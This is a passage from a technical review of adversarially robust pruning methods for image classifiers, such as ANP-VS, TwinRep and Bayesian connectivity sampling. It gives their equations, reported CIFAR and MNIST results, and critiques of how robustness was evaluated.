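ANP-VS starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. For each batch of images, it attacks the current masked network with PGD and then updates the weights and the mask, each with its own loss. The weights minimise

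$$\min_\theta\; J(\theta \odot m) + \lambda\, V(\theta \odot m) ,$$

where $J$ combines the training loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones. The second term is the vulnerability suppression loss, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The mask $m$ has one entry per feature, so a zero removes a whole neuron or filter. It minimises the robust loss $R(\theta\odot m)$.

The mask's loss does not include the vulnerability $V$, although Madaan and colleagues describe the method as pruning highly vulnerable features. A feature is removed if the network can withstand attacks without it, regardless of how far attacks shift that feature. Vulnerability affects the choice only indirectly, because the suppression loss changes the weights that the mask is applied to. In this respect, ANP-VS is closer to HYDRA than its description suggests.

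### Masks drawn from a probability distribution

HYDRA ranks scores and keeps the top ones. ANP-VS instead gives each feature a probability $\pi_k$ of staying and draws the mask at random during training. The scheme comes from beta-Bernoulli dropout, a Bayesian pruning method for ordinary networks. A strict zero-or-one draw would block the gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute:

$$m_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\log\frac{\pi_k\,u}{(1-\pi_k)(1-u)}\right), \qquad u \text{ uniform between 0 and 1} .$$

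With $\pi_k = 0.9$, the logarithm is positive whenever $u$ exceeds 0.1, which happens nine times out of ten. A low temperature $\tau$ pushes $m_k$ close to 1 in those cases and close to 0 in the rest. Because the formula is smooth in $\pi_k$, gradient descent can adjust the probability without a straight-through estimator.

The probability $\pi_k$ is itself uncertain. Its distribution $q$ is a Kumaraswamy distribution with two learned parameters, $a_k$ and $b_k$. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, the chance that $\pi_k$ is at most $t$ is

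$$\Pr(\pi_k \le t) = 1 - \big(1 - t^{\,a_k}\big)^{b_k} .$$

The full objective for the mask is

$$\min_{a,\,b}\; -\sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n+\delta_n;\, \theta\odot m)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) .$$

The first term is the classification loss on attacked images, averaged over random masks. The second penalises the distance between $q$ and a prior distribution $p$, under which a feature stays with an average probability of only about one in 10,000. With $c = 10^{-4}$, $\gamma$ for Euler's constant and $\Psi$ for the digamma function, the penalty has an exact formula:

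$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_k\left[\frac{a_k-c}{a_k}\Big(-\gamma-\Psi(b_k)-\frac{1}{b_k}\Big)+\log\frac{a_k b_k}{c}-\frac{b_k-1}{b_k}\right] .$$

The KL divergence between $q$ and the prior is zero at $a_k = c$ and $b_k = 1$, where the two are equal. At $a_k = b_k = 1$, where the feature is kept half the time on average, it is about 8.2. Keeping the feature that often improves the objective only if it lowers the loss, summed over the attacked training images, by more than $8.2\beta$.

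The paper evidently contains two slips. It gives the objective with its signs reversed but still minimises it, which would train the mask to misclassify attacked images. It also removes features whose expected *drop* probability is below 0.001, but this threshold must be for the probability of keeping a feature.

The user cannot set the sparsity directly. A larger $\beta$ removes more features. For VGG-16, Madaan and colleagues tried values from 1 to 8 to see what sparsity each produced.

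### Accuracy, vulnerability and size

The table gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, and vulnerability. The MNIST network is LeNet-5 and the others are VGG-16. The perturbation bound is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the other two datasets, slightly below the usual 8/255. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.3 / 0.0 / 0.129 | 92.8 / 13.8 / 0.077 | 67.4 / 2.8 / 0.143 |
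| Bayesian pruning without attacks | 99.3 / 0.0 / 0.091 | 92.9 / 14.3 / 0.037 | 69.4 / 3.1 / 0.067 |
| Adversarial training | 99.1 / 88.0 / 0.045 | 87.5 / 49.9 / 0.050 | 57.8 / 19.1 / 0.079 |
| The same, from a pretrained network | 99.2 / 88.3 / 0.412 | 87.5 / 52.3 / 0.041 | 57.1 / 19.9 / 0.071 |
| The same, for a Bayesian network | 99.2 / 88.4 / 0.364 | 86.7 / 51.9 / 0.267 | 53.8 / 19.4 / 0.446 |
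| TRADES | 99.1 / 89.7 / 0.037 | 80.3 / 52.1 / 0.045 | 56.7 / 21.2 / 0.065 |
| ADMM | 99.0 / 88.5 / 0.041 | 78.2 / 47.4 / 0.034 | 52.5 / 19.7 / 0.060 |
| ANP-VS | 99.1 / 91.3 / 0.017 | 88.2 / 56.2 / 0.019 | 59.2 / 22.4 / 0.035 |

ANP-VS has the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.6, 4.0 and 1.1 points over the next best method. On both CIFAR datasets it also has the best clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks. For CIFAR-10, the 4.0-point gain is a fairer measure than the 6.4-point gain over plain adversarial training, because ANP-VS also starts from a pretrained network.

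ANP-VS removed 84.2 per cent of units (neurons or filters) on MNIST, 76.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 66.8 per cent on CIFAR-100. These figures need converting to shares of weights before they can be compared with HYDRA's or HARP's. The share of weights removed is higher. For example, if two successive layers each keep a quarter of their units, only a sixteenth of the weights between them remain.

The layer widths that Madaan and colleagues list are enough to calculate weight sparsity for two datasets. The MNIST network shrinks from 20, 50, 800 and 500 units per layer to 7, 21, 147 and 46. That leaves about 11,100 of its 430,500 weights, a sparsity of 97 per cent. The CIFAR-100 network keeps about 1.6 of 15.0 million weights, a sparsity of 89 per cent. Its early layers are nearly intact, and most of the cuts are in the wide later layers.

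The same widths cast doubt on the memory savings. Madaan and colleagues define memory as the storage for feature maps and report that the pruned CIFAR-100 network needs 16.7 per cent of the original amount. But the early layers have by far the largest maps, and with those layers intact the pruned network would still need about 82 per cent. The widths are consistent with the claim that pruning halves the number of operations.

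On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ANP-VS outperformed dense adversarial training until about 80 per cent of the units had been pruned, after which both clean and robust accuracy declined. Even when sparsity is measured in weights, the CIFAR-100 result is at about 90 per cent, a level at which plain magnitude pruning still works tolerably in other experiments. The results do not include a VGG-16 with 99 per cent of its weights removed, the case that HYDRA and HARP were designed for.

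### What the masks add and what the suppression loss adds

Madaan and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately. Each entry gives robust accuracy and vulnerability.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.0 / 0.045 | 49.9 / 0.050 | 19.1 / 0.079 |
| With suppression loss only | 90.4 / 0.022 | 51.5 / 0.024 | 20.1 / 0.061 |
| With masks only | 90.1 / 0.020 | 55.6 / 0.022 | 22.2 / 0.037 |
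| With both (ANP-VS) | 91.3 / 0.011 | 56.2 / 0.016 | 22.4 / 0.035 |

The masks account for most of the improvement on the CIFAR datasets. Adding the suppression loss to the masks gains another 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100, less than the standard deviations of the masks-only results (0.9 and 1.1). The suppression loss helps more on MNIST. Part of the masks' gain may come from pretraining, since adversarial training from a pretrained network reached 52.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 without pruning.

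The CIFAR-10 column is awkward for the theory behind the method. The suppression loss and the masks reduce vulnerability by almost the same amount, to 0.024 and 0.022, but the masks gain 5.8 points of robust accuracy and the suppression loss only 1.7. Whatever makes the masks useful, it isn't the average shift of the features. (The vulnerability values are themselves a little uncertain. The main results put the full method at 0.017 on MNIST and 0.019 on CIFAR-10, higher than the ablation does.)

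Madaan and colleagues also ran a comparison close to the experiment that HYDRA's reviewer asked for. They learned a mask by Bayesian pruning on clean images, froze it, and then trained the remaining network adversarially. The resulting network was slightly more robust than a dense adversarially trained network but less accurate on clean images, and ANP-VS did clearly better on both measures. The result favours choosing the mask from attacked images, but the comparison doesn't isolate that choice, because ANP-VS also lets the mask and the weights adapt to each other and adds the suppression loss.

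The type of mask also affects robustness. A second version, based on the variational information bottleneck, multiplies each feature by random noise with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and adds a penalty of $\log(1+\mu^2/\sigma^2)$ that favours noise that is large relative to the signal. On CIFAR-10, it removed about the same share of units as the first version but reached 53.4 per cent robust accuracy instead of 56.2, which is only about a point better than adversarial training from a pretrained network.

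### Does a large shift make a feature harmful?

In the main results, networks with lower vulnerability are not consistently more robust across training methods, as they should be if internal shifts were the main cause of misclassification. On CIFAR-10, Bayesian pruning without attacks has lower vulnerability than adversarial training (0.037 against 0.050), yet its robust accuracy is 14.3 per cent. The adversarially trained Bayesian network has the highest vulnerability, 0.267, but its robust accuracy is 51.9 per cent. On MNIST, adversarial training from a pretrained network produces three times the vulnerability of ordinary training, but its robust accuracy is 88.3 per cent, compared with zero for ordinary training.

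One reason is that the size of a feature's shift doesn't indicate its direction. In the two-feature example, A moves nearly twenty times as far as B, but any threshold between 1 and 3 still separates the cat from the dog after the attack. B hardly moves, but the attack reverses which animal has the higher value. Removing A because it shifts more would leave the classifier with B, which gives the wrong answer under attack.

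*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) defines robust features in a way that avoids this problem. It calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if the correlation holds under the worst permitted attack. An attacker can make a useful but non-robust feature point to the wrong label. By that definition, A is robust and B is not. A network trained on clean images relies on both kinds, since both lower the loss.

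A non-robust feature may still be worth keeping. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes two defences for dense networks, CAS and CIFS, that suppress non-robust channels separately for each image. A later defence, FSR, adjusts non-robust features instead of discarding them, on the grounds that they still carry useful information. Pruning can't do either, because it removes a filter for every image.

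The measure also depends on each feature's scale, which training can change freely. Multiplying A by 0.01 and its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every prediction the same but lowers A's vulnerability from 1.5 to 0.015, below B's. This rescaling is exact with ReLU layers, and batch normalisation does not prevent it because its scaling factors are trainable. The suppression loss can therefore fall without any gain in robustness. Dividing each shift by the feature's typical size would remove this dependence on scale. *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck (2022)* instead sorts features by how much variation each one can tolerate before the prediction suffers.

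Pruning also lowers the average mechanically, because removed units count as having zero vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, ANP-VS removes 76.5 per cent of the units. If every layer had lost the same share, an overall value of 0.019 would mean that the surviving features move by 0.081 on average, more than in the dense adversarially trained network. The layers lose different shares, so the true figure may be lower, but a drop in $V$ after pruning does not show that the remaining features have become more stable.

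The masks can still be useful despite these objections, because they are trained to minimize the robust loss and so can keep a feature like A. The objections weaken the case for the suppression loss and for low vulnerability as the explanation for the results.

### Which attacks the results rest on

Madaan and colleagues tested robustness with PGD and with adversarial examples transferred from another network. They did not use AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack on the pruned network itself. ANP-VS's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 56.2 per cent as the number of PGD steps rose from 40 to 1,000, from which they conclude that an attacker gains almost nothing from extra effort.

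A flat result from 40 to 1,000 steps is poor evidence that the attack is strong, because the undefended network in the same test gave a flat result too. It kept 13.8 per cent accuracy under 40 steps and 13.7 per cent under 1,000, although a network without any defence should lose nearly all its accuracy at this bound. In the PwoA experiments, 20 steps of PGD brought networks trained with the ordinary loss below 1 per cent. The attack may have run out of usable gradients, a failure Croce and Hein traced to very confident networks, and more steps cannot fix that. Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident, so the ANP-VS figure may be less inflated.

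Other checks are mildly encouraging. Transferred attacks succeeded less often than direct ones, leaving robust accuracy at 71.4 per cent, as expected when gradients work properly. At a perturbation bound of 0.07, robust accuracy fell to 26.9 per cent. Plots of the loss around an image also looked smoother than for adversarial training, though these plots cover only two of thousands of directions. The survey by Piras and colleagues does not include ANP-VS among its 26 methods, so its re-tests do not show whether the method's reported robustness holds up.

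### Four other ways to find fragile filters

Several later methods also aim to remove the parts of a network that attacks exploit, but they measure fragility differently. Piras and colleagues classify four of these methods without re-testing any.

FSRP looks at the frequency content of a filter's output. A Fourier transform splits a feature map into low frequencies, which describe smooth changes across the image, and high frequencies, which describe fine detail. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust filter pruning guided by deep frequency-features for edge intelligence*, found that robust networks attend more to the low frequencies of attacked images' feature maps. They score each filter by

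$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{low-frequency content}}{\text{high-frequency content}}$$

and remove the lowest-scoring filters layer by layer. Shrinking a feature map reduces both parts equally, so this score does not have the scale problem of ANP-VS. Qian and colleagues report a 14.1 per cent improvement in robust accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 90 per cent sparsity. They measured it with AutoAttack, which makes FSRP the best tested of the four.

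Other studies support the premise only in part. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) found that adversarial training greatly reduces a network's sensitivity to high-frequency noise, which fits the idea that robust networks rely on low frequencies. But according to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), the attacks that still succeed against adversarially trained networks work through low and middle frequencies. Filters that respond to fine detail might therefore be safe to remove because the network hardly uses them, not because they cause its remaining weakness. Both studies analysed frequencies in the input, so they test FSRP's score for feature maps only indirectly.

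*Batch Normalization Assisted Adversarial Pruning* (BNAP; Wei, Zhu and Xia, 2021) obtains a similar signal with less computation. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a trained factor. Piras and colleagues explain that BNAP treats this factor as an indicator of high-frequency content and multiplies it by the weights to score their importance. Computing the score requires no new attack, since any information about robustness is already in the trained values. The score omits the division by the channel's spread, which also affects how strongly a weight acts on the output. BNAP's robustness results come from PGD attacks.

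*Adversarial Network Pruning By Filter Robustness Estimation* (FRE; Zhuang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much each filter contributes to the adversarial training loss, much as MAD does for single weights, and prunes in several rounds. On VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 at 90 per cent sparsity, the paper reports a lead of 12 to 37 per cent in robust accuracy over earlier methods. Given the size of that lead, the comparison probably includes methods whose robust accuracy had almost collapsed. The PGD attack used to measure robust accuracy ran for fewer than ten steps.

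Unlike the other methods, RFP does not use adversarial training. Lim, Roh and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness-Aware Filter Pruning for Robust Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, train on a "robust dataset", whose images contain only features that an attack cannot easily change. They then prune the filters with the largest gradients, which they link to the remaining non-robust features. Other methods use large gradients in the opposite way. For example, FlyingBird, which prunes during adversarial training, uses them to choose which weights to restore. A large gradient means that the loss is sensitive to a parameter, but it does not determine whether removing the parameter would help.

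Lim and colleagues report 52.1 per cent accuracy under PGD, 3.8 per cent better than training on the robust dataset alone. The size of the gain is uncertain, because a master's thesis on the same method, *적대적 공격 대응 신경망을 위한 강인함 기반 필터 프루닝 방법* (Lim, 2022), gives 3.8 per cent in its English abstract and 6.24 per cent in its Korean one. Lim and colleagues also claim to be the first to use filter pruning for robustness, but they overlook ANP-VS.

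### What became of the idea

The most direct successor to ANP-VS is *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Modified Latent Vulnerability utilizing Feature Robustness* (Lim and Chung, 2021), which changes only the suppression loss. It reports at most 1.12 per cent better accuracy under attack. This is consistent with the ablation, where the suppression loss added little once the masks were in place.

*Beyond Pruning Criteria* (2024) measures sensitivity to attacks for each layer instead of each feature and prunes the sensitive layers less, an approach related to HARP. It argues that fine-tuning and how much is pruned from each layer matter more than the rule for ranking weights.

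Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive robust optimization method based on structured pruning and adversarial training*, drop the feature measure. Like ANP-VS, their method updates the mask during adversarial training, but it also adapts how often training and pruning alternate. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report a 10.3 per cent gain in robust accuracy at 70 per cent sparsity and a 15.5 per cent gain above 90 per cent sparsity. The adaptive schedule improves on a fixed one by 1.3 to 8.5 per cent.

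## Choosing the mask while the network trains

ANP-VS updates its mask and weights together, but it starts from a pretrained network, as ADMM, HYDRA and HARP do. Five other methods start from random weights and produce a pruned network in a single adversarial training run. This avoids pretraining and lets the weights adapt to the mask as it forms. However, the weights are far from their final values early in training, so a connection may look useless only because it is still untrained. Most of these methods therefore let removed weights return. Piras and colleagues describe this regrowth as a general feature of pruning during training, but TwinRep, one of the five, does not use it.

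### TwinRep: every weight as a product

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, replace the weights with the entrywise product of two trained factors,

$$\theta = W_1 \odot W_2 ,$$

so a weight of 0.09 might be 0.9 times 0.1, or 0.3 times 0.3. Training takes 100 passes over the data with 10-step PGD attacks. After 30 passes, TwinRep keeps the weights whose products have the largest absolute values and permanently removes the rest. Only the survivors train for the remaining 70 passes. Multiplying the factors at the end gives an ordinary sparse network with no extra weights.

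The factors matter because of weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every trained number slightly at each step. Let a single weight be $w = ab$. Decay with strength $\lambda$ on both factors amounts to adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the robust loss. Since $(|a|-|b|)^2$ can't be negative,

$$a^2 + b^2 \;\ge\; 2|ab| = 2|w| ,$$

with equality when both factors have the absolute value $\sqrt{|w|}$. For the weight of 0.09, the factors 0.9 and 0.1 have squares that sum to 0.82, while 0.3 and 0.3 reach the minimum of 0.18. The cheapest way to produce a weight of $w$ therefore costs $\lambda|w|$, and training the factors amounts to solving

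$$\min_\theta\; R(\theta) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j| .$$

This is an absolute-value penalty, also called an $\ell_1$ penalty or lasso, which is known for setting weights to exactly zero. Ordinary weight decay penalises $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ instead, so it pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks. With the published $\lambda$ of 0.0002, an opposing loss slope of only 0.000002 is enough to keep a weight at 0.01 under ordinary decay. Under the absolute-value penalty, the slope must be 0.0002, a hundred times as steep.

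The argument also requires the factors to become equal in size, which decay brings about. The loss changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their difference, and decay shrinks that difference steadily. For CIFAR-10, by a rough calculation from the published learning rate, momentum and batch size, the difference falls to about 1 per cent of its starting value by the time TwinRep prunes.

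Li and colleagues do not derive this penalty. They multiply out one decay step,

$$(a-\lambda a)(b-\lambda b) = w - 2\lambda w + \lambda^2 w ,$$

drop the tiny last term and conclude that decay on the factors is equivalent to ordinary decay on the weight. The algebra is correct, but it leaves out the other half of the update. If $g$ is the slope of the robust loss with respect to $w$, the slopes for the factors are $gb$ and $ga$. Once the factors are equal in size, a step of size $\eta$ changes the weight by about

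$$\Delta w \approx -2\eta\,|w|\,\big(g + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)\big) .$$

The bracket is the slope of $R + \lambda|w|$. Decay is relatively stronger on small weights because the loss term shrinks along with the weight, although the decay term alone looks like ordinary decay. Li and colleagues note later in the paper that the factors receive smaller gradients and that decay has more effect as a result.

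The factor $|w|$ in front also makes weights near zero change very slowly. TwinRep therefore tends to keep small weights small even before pruning, much as HYDRA's score updates favour weights that are already large.

Decay on the factors changes the training objective by adding the same kind of penalty that RSR, an earlier method, adds explicitly. This qualifies two claims by Li and colleagues: that TwinRep is an alternative to penalties, which they say force a choice between robustness and sparsity, and that it leaves the training objective unchanged. They also say that RSR does not work for very sparse networks. Any advantage TwinRep has over RSR must come from the strength of the penalty, the training schedule or the way the factors approach the minimum. A run with an explicit absolute-value penalty of the same strength would help to separate these, but the experiments don't include one.

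Doubling the number of trainable parameters adds no capacity to the network, because a product of two numbers can only represent what a single number can. The paper also credits the doubling with improving robustness, but its dense networks are marginally less robust than ordinary ones.

### What the factors gain

The most direct comparison applies the same pruning to ResNet-18 with ordinary weights and with TwinRep's factored weights. The table lists clean and robust accuracy for ordinary weights, then for TwinRep.

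| Data | Dense | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5 / 51.1 → 81.2 / 50.0 | 78.0 / 48.2 → 78.8 / 49.3 | 71.2 / 40.5 → 76.2 / 47.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0 / 27.2 → 51.8 / 27.0 | 48.8 / 25.6 → 51.3 / 26.7 | 41.2 / 20.6 → 49.3 / 24.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.6 / 21.4 → 45.5 / 21.3 | 42.5 / 19.4 → 44.5 / 20.8 | 28.0 / 12.6 → 38.5 / 17.6 |

The factors add little more than a point of robust accuracy at 90 per cent sparsity, but 4.3 to 6.6 points at 99 per cent, where they also raise clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by more than 10 points. This pattern is expected from a penalty that drives most weights close to zero before pruning, because pruning then removes little of value.

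Other observations fit this explanation. Histograms of ResNet-18's weights need a scale about 100,000 times finer for TwinRep than for ordinary adversarial training, although part of this difference may be harmless shrinking of whole filters, which batch normalisation cancels out. When Li and colleagues pruned VGG-16 only after all 100 passes of training, without fine-tuning, TwinRep stayed robust at 99 per cent sparsity while the network with ordinary weights did not. When they multiplied the factors together before training, the network started with smaller weights but ended up like an ordinary one, so the benefit comes from training with two factors and not from the small starting values alone.

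The comparison with other pruning methods is more mixed. It includes Bayesian connectivity sampling, which keeps the network sparse throughout training (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2021, *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*). The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. All networks used the TRADES loss, and those for CIFAR-10 also used 500,000 extra images.

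| Network and data | Sparsity | HYDRA | Connectivity sampling | TwinRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 80.5 / 45.5 | 80.9 / 45.0 | 81.4 / 47.1 |
| | 99% | 73.2 / 37.2 | 74.0 / 37.4 | 77.8 / 42.1 |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 83.7 / 51.7 | 84.8 / 49.8 | 83.7 / 51.7 |
| | 99% | 75.6 / 42.8 | 76.9 / 40.2 | 75.9 / 42.9 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 90% | 89.2 / 45.5 | 89.4 / 44.9 | 89.6 / 46.1 |
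| | 99% | 84.4 / 38.8 | 86.4 / 40.8 | 88.3 / 44.2 |
| WRN-28-4, SVHN | 90% | 94.4 / 30.6 | 92.8 / 47.0 | 90.9 / 53.9 |
| | 99% | 88.9 / 26.7 | 89.5 / 45.8 | 89.3 / 45.8 |

On VGG-16 at 99 per cent sparsity, TwinRep leads HYDRA by about 5 points. On WRN-28-4 for CIFAR-10, the two are level. Li and colleagues suggest that their common settings limited TwinRep's performance on WRN-28-4, and report that a decay of 0.0005, which would mean a stronger penalty, works better. HYDRA's results for WRN-28-4 on SVHN seem to come from a failed training run, because the 90 per cent sparse network had 88.8 per cent accuracy under a single-step attack but only 43.9 per cent under 50 steps of PGD.

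Differences in layer-wise sparsity complicate the comparison between TwinRep and HYDRA. According to Piras and colleagues, TwinRep ranks weights across the whole network, so its layers can lose different shares of their weights. On VGG-16 at 99 per cent sparsity, using LAMP's unequal shares improved HYDRA by more than TwinRep's lead over it, so TwinRep's factors may not be the reason for that lead.

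With plain adversarial training instead of TRADES, TwinRep had the highest robust accuracy at 99 per cent sparsity on all five architectures tested, beating the next best method by 2.3 to 4.2 points. Li and colleagues also developed a variant that removes filters, which multiplies each layer by a square matrix instead of using an entrywise product.

### Bayesian connectivity sampling

TwinRep trains all the weights for 30 passes before it removes any. Özdenizci and Legenstein instead fix the number of active connections at the start and change which ones are active during training, so they never train a dense network. Bellec, Kappel and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *Deep Rewiring* for ordinary training on hardware that limits how many connections a network can have.

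Each possible connection $k$ has a fixed sign $s_k$, either 1 or −1, and a trained number $\phi_k$ for its magnitude. The weight in the network is

$$w_k = \begin{cases} s_k\,\phi_k & \text{if } \phi_k > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A connection is thus active while $\phi_k$ is positive. The method treats the choice of connections and weights as a problem of Bayesian inference. A prior $p(\phi)$ expresses a preference for sparse networks before any data arrive, and the robust loss takes the place of the usual fit to the data. The two combine into a posterior distribution, under which a configuration is more probable if it is sparse and withstands attacks:

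$$-\log p(\phi \mid \text{data}) = R(w) - \log p(\phi) + \text{constant} .$$

Minimising this expression would give one best configuration. Özdenizci and Legenstein instead draw samples from the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent. In its standard form, one update for an active connection is

$$\phi_k \leftarrow \phi_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \phi_k}\big[R(w) - \log p(\phi)\big] + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\nu_k ,$$

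where $\nu_k$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The gradient moves the network towards probable configurations, and the noise keeps it from settling on one of them too early.

A prior proportional to $e^{-\alpha\phi_k}$ contributes $-\eta\alpha$ to each update, a constant pull towards zero like the one that TwinRep's factors produce. An active connection survives only if the robust loss pushes its magnitude up at least as strongly. For example, a connection with sign −1 and magnitude 0.02 acts as a weight of −0.02. An update that lowers the magnitude by 0.03 takes it below zero, which removes the connection. The method then activates a randomly chosen inactive connection to keep the number of active connections constant. *Balance is Essence* (2023) describes this rule as pruning all negative weights, but "negative" must refer to $\phi_k$, since the network keeps weights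 of both signs.

The limit applies to the whole network, and connections can move between layers. Training therefore determines each layer's sparsity, as in HARP, but this method does not protect small layers. This is why BCS-P, as the method is also called, removed almost all of VGG-16's input layer.

### Does moving the connections help?

Small networks trained adversarially from scratch did badly in both the ADMM and HYDRA experiments, so a sparse network might do badly too. Rewiring might avoid this because training tests many more connections over a run than the network contains at any moment.

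Özdenizci and Legenstein compared their sampling method, which rewires the network during training, with two controls on CIFAR-10. One control trained a sparse network with fixed random connections. The other also kept its connections fixed, but gave each layer the number of connections that the sampling method had converged to. Rewiring did better than both, so its advantage does not come from layer-wise sparsity alone. These controls do not show whether the final mask is good in itself or whether the weights benefit from the changes during training. Training a network with the final mask from new random weights would separate the two explanations.

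How connectivity sampling compares with HYDRA depends on the training loss. With plain adversarial training at 99 per cent sparsity, Li and colleagues list higher robust accuracy for connectivity sampling on four of five architectures, including 42.1 against 37.9 per cent on VGG-16. HYDRA leads on the largest network, WRN-34-10, by 51.1 to 49.9 per cent. With TRADES and extra images on CIFAR-10, connectivity sampling is level with HYDRA on VGG-16 and about 2 points behind on WRN-28-4. The claim in the original paper's abstract that its networks are superior to those from robustness-aware pruning is therefore too general. Still, the closeness of the results is notable because HYDRA prunes a robust dense network, while the networks from connectivity sampling were never dense.

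### Other ways to bring weights back

Random regrowth has to try many useless connections to find a good one. *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues, 2021) instead guides regrowth with momentum, a running average of past gradients. Its method, DNR, starts with a sparse mask on random weights and trains on the sum of a clean loss and a loss on attacked images. A further term penalises the distance between the weights and their masked copy, much as in ADMM. DNR removes the smallest weights and restores more connections in layers with higher normalised momentum, on the reasoning that the loss is still changing quickly with those layers' weights. Averaging the gradients makes the choice less dependent on a single batch. DNR can also remove whole channels, and it reaches its target sparsity in one training run.

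In-train pruning, from Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*, learns a continuous mask value $M$ for each weight or channel alongside the weights. The binary mask is

$$M_b = \mathrm{round}\big(\tfrac12\tanh(M) + \tfrac12\big) ,$$

so anything with a negative mask value is removed and can return if the value rises above zero. All mask values start at 1, and a straight-through estimator carries the gradient past the rounding. The mask's loss includes the penalty

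$$\max\big(\text{operations now}/\text{operations when dense} - \psi^*,\; 0\big) ,$$

where $\psi^*$ is the target. HARP's later penalty has the same form but counts weights. Because this one counts operations, it presses hardest on the layers that take the most computation. The mask can change from pass 20 to pass 240 of 300, and then it freezes so that the weights can settle.

Vemparala and colleagues compared this with AMC, which uses reinforcement learning to decide how to prune a trained network, followed by 30 passes of adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 for a pruning target of 30 per cent of the original operations.

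| Network | What is removed | Search after training | In-train pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | single weights | 79.1 / 40.4 | 78.4 / 38.6 |
| | channels | 67.0 / 33.9 | 72.9 / 34.3 |
| ResNet-56 | single weights | 83.9 / 41.0 | 83.2 / 38.6 |
| | channels | 74.8 / 37.0 | 83.4 / 36.9 |

Learning the mask during training improves clean accuracy when whole channels are removed, but gives slightly lower clean accuracy and robustness when single weights are removed. The paper describes robustness as similar throughout, but with milder channel pruning of ResNet-56, to 50 or 70 per cent of operations, in-train pruning is 5.0 to 5.6 points less robust. This gap may come from the searched networks' extra fine-tuning rather than from the mask. Those networks were more robust than the dense ResNet-56, which reached only 38.5 per cent, so the fine-tuning may have corrected overfitting from the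 300-pass run.

FlyingBird, introduced in *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), uses the simplest directed rule. It removes the active weights with the smallest absolute values and restores the missing ones with the largest gradients. The size of a missing weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would fall if the weight moved from zero in the better direction. HYDRA's score multiplies this gradient by the weight's trained value, which a network trained from scratch does not have. Chen and colleagues introduced sparsity partly to narrow the gap between robustness on training and test images, and partly to reduce the computation adversarial training requires.

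### Training cost and peak memory

The number of passes over the data is a poor measure of cost on its own, because attacks take up most of adversarial training. A 10-step attack needs ten gradient computations per image before the one that updates the weights, while the single-step attack of in-train pruning needs only one. Assuming 10-step attacks for the other three methods, the totals are:

| Method | Passes, including pretraining | Gradient computations per image |
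|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 300 | 3,300 |
| HYDRA | 220 | 2,420 |
| TwinRep | 100 | 1,100 |
| In-train pruning | 300 | 600 |

TwinRep needs less than half as much computation as HYDRA, almost entirely because it skips dense pretraining. If a robust dense network is already available, HYDRA needs 120 further passes, compared with 100 for TwinRep. The same dense network can also be reused for several sparsities, whereas a single-run method must start again for each one. In-train pruning uses the least computation because it trains with a weaker attack, which a three-step pipeline could also use. Li and colleagues say that connectivity sampling takes less training time than HYDRA, but they don't give a figure.

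Pruning during training saves less memory than the sparsity suggests. TwinRep stores two numbers for every weight, but Li and colleagues measured only 1.22 times the memory of ordinary training at a batch size of 128, because the layers' outputs for the images take up most of the memory. If doubling the stored weights adds 22 per cent, storing almost none of them could save at most about 22 per cent on the same network and batch size.

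Connectivity sampling can come closest to that limit because it picks new connections at random and so never needs a gradient for a missing one. Özdenizci and Legenstein promote it for training directly on hardware with a fixed number of connections. FlyingBird and DNR must calculate gradients for missing weights to rank them, and in-train pruning keeps every weight and mask value in memory so that any weight can return.

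## Removing whole filters or single weights

HYDRA, HARP and MAD get their best results by removing single weights. The pruned networks keep the same layers, with zeros scattered through them, and an ordinary processor takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Filter pruning leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any hardware, but it usually loses some robust accuracy. This loss is harder to determine than it appears from the published tables, because "90 per cent sparsity" can mean different things for filters and for weights.

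### What each choice deletes

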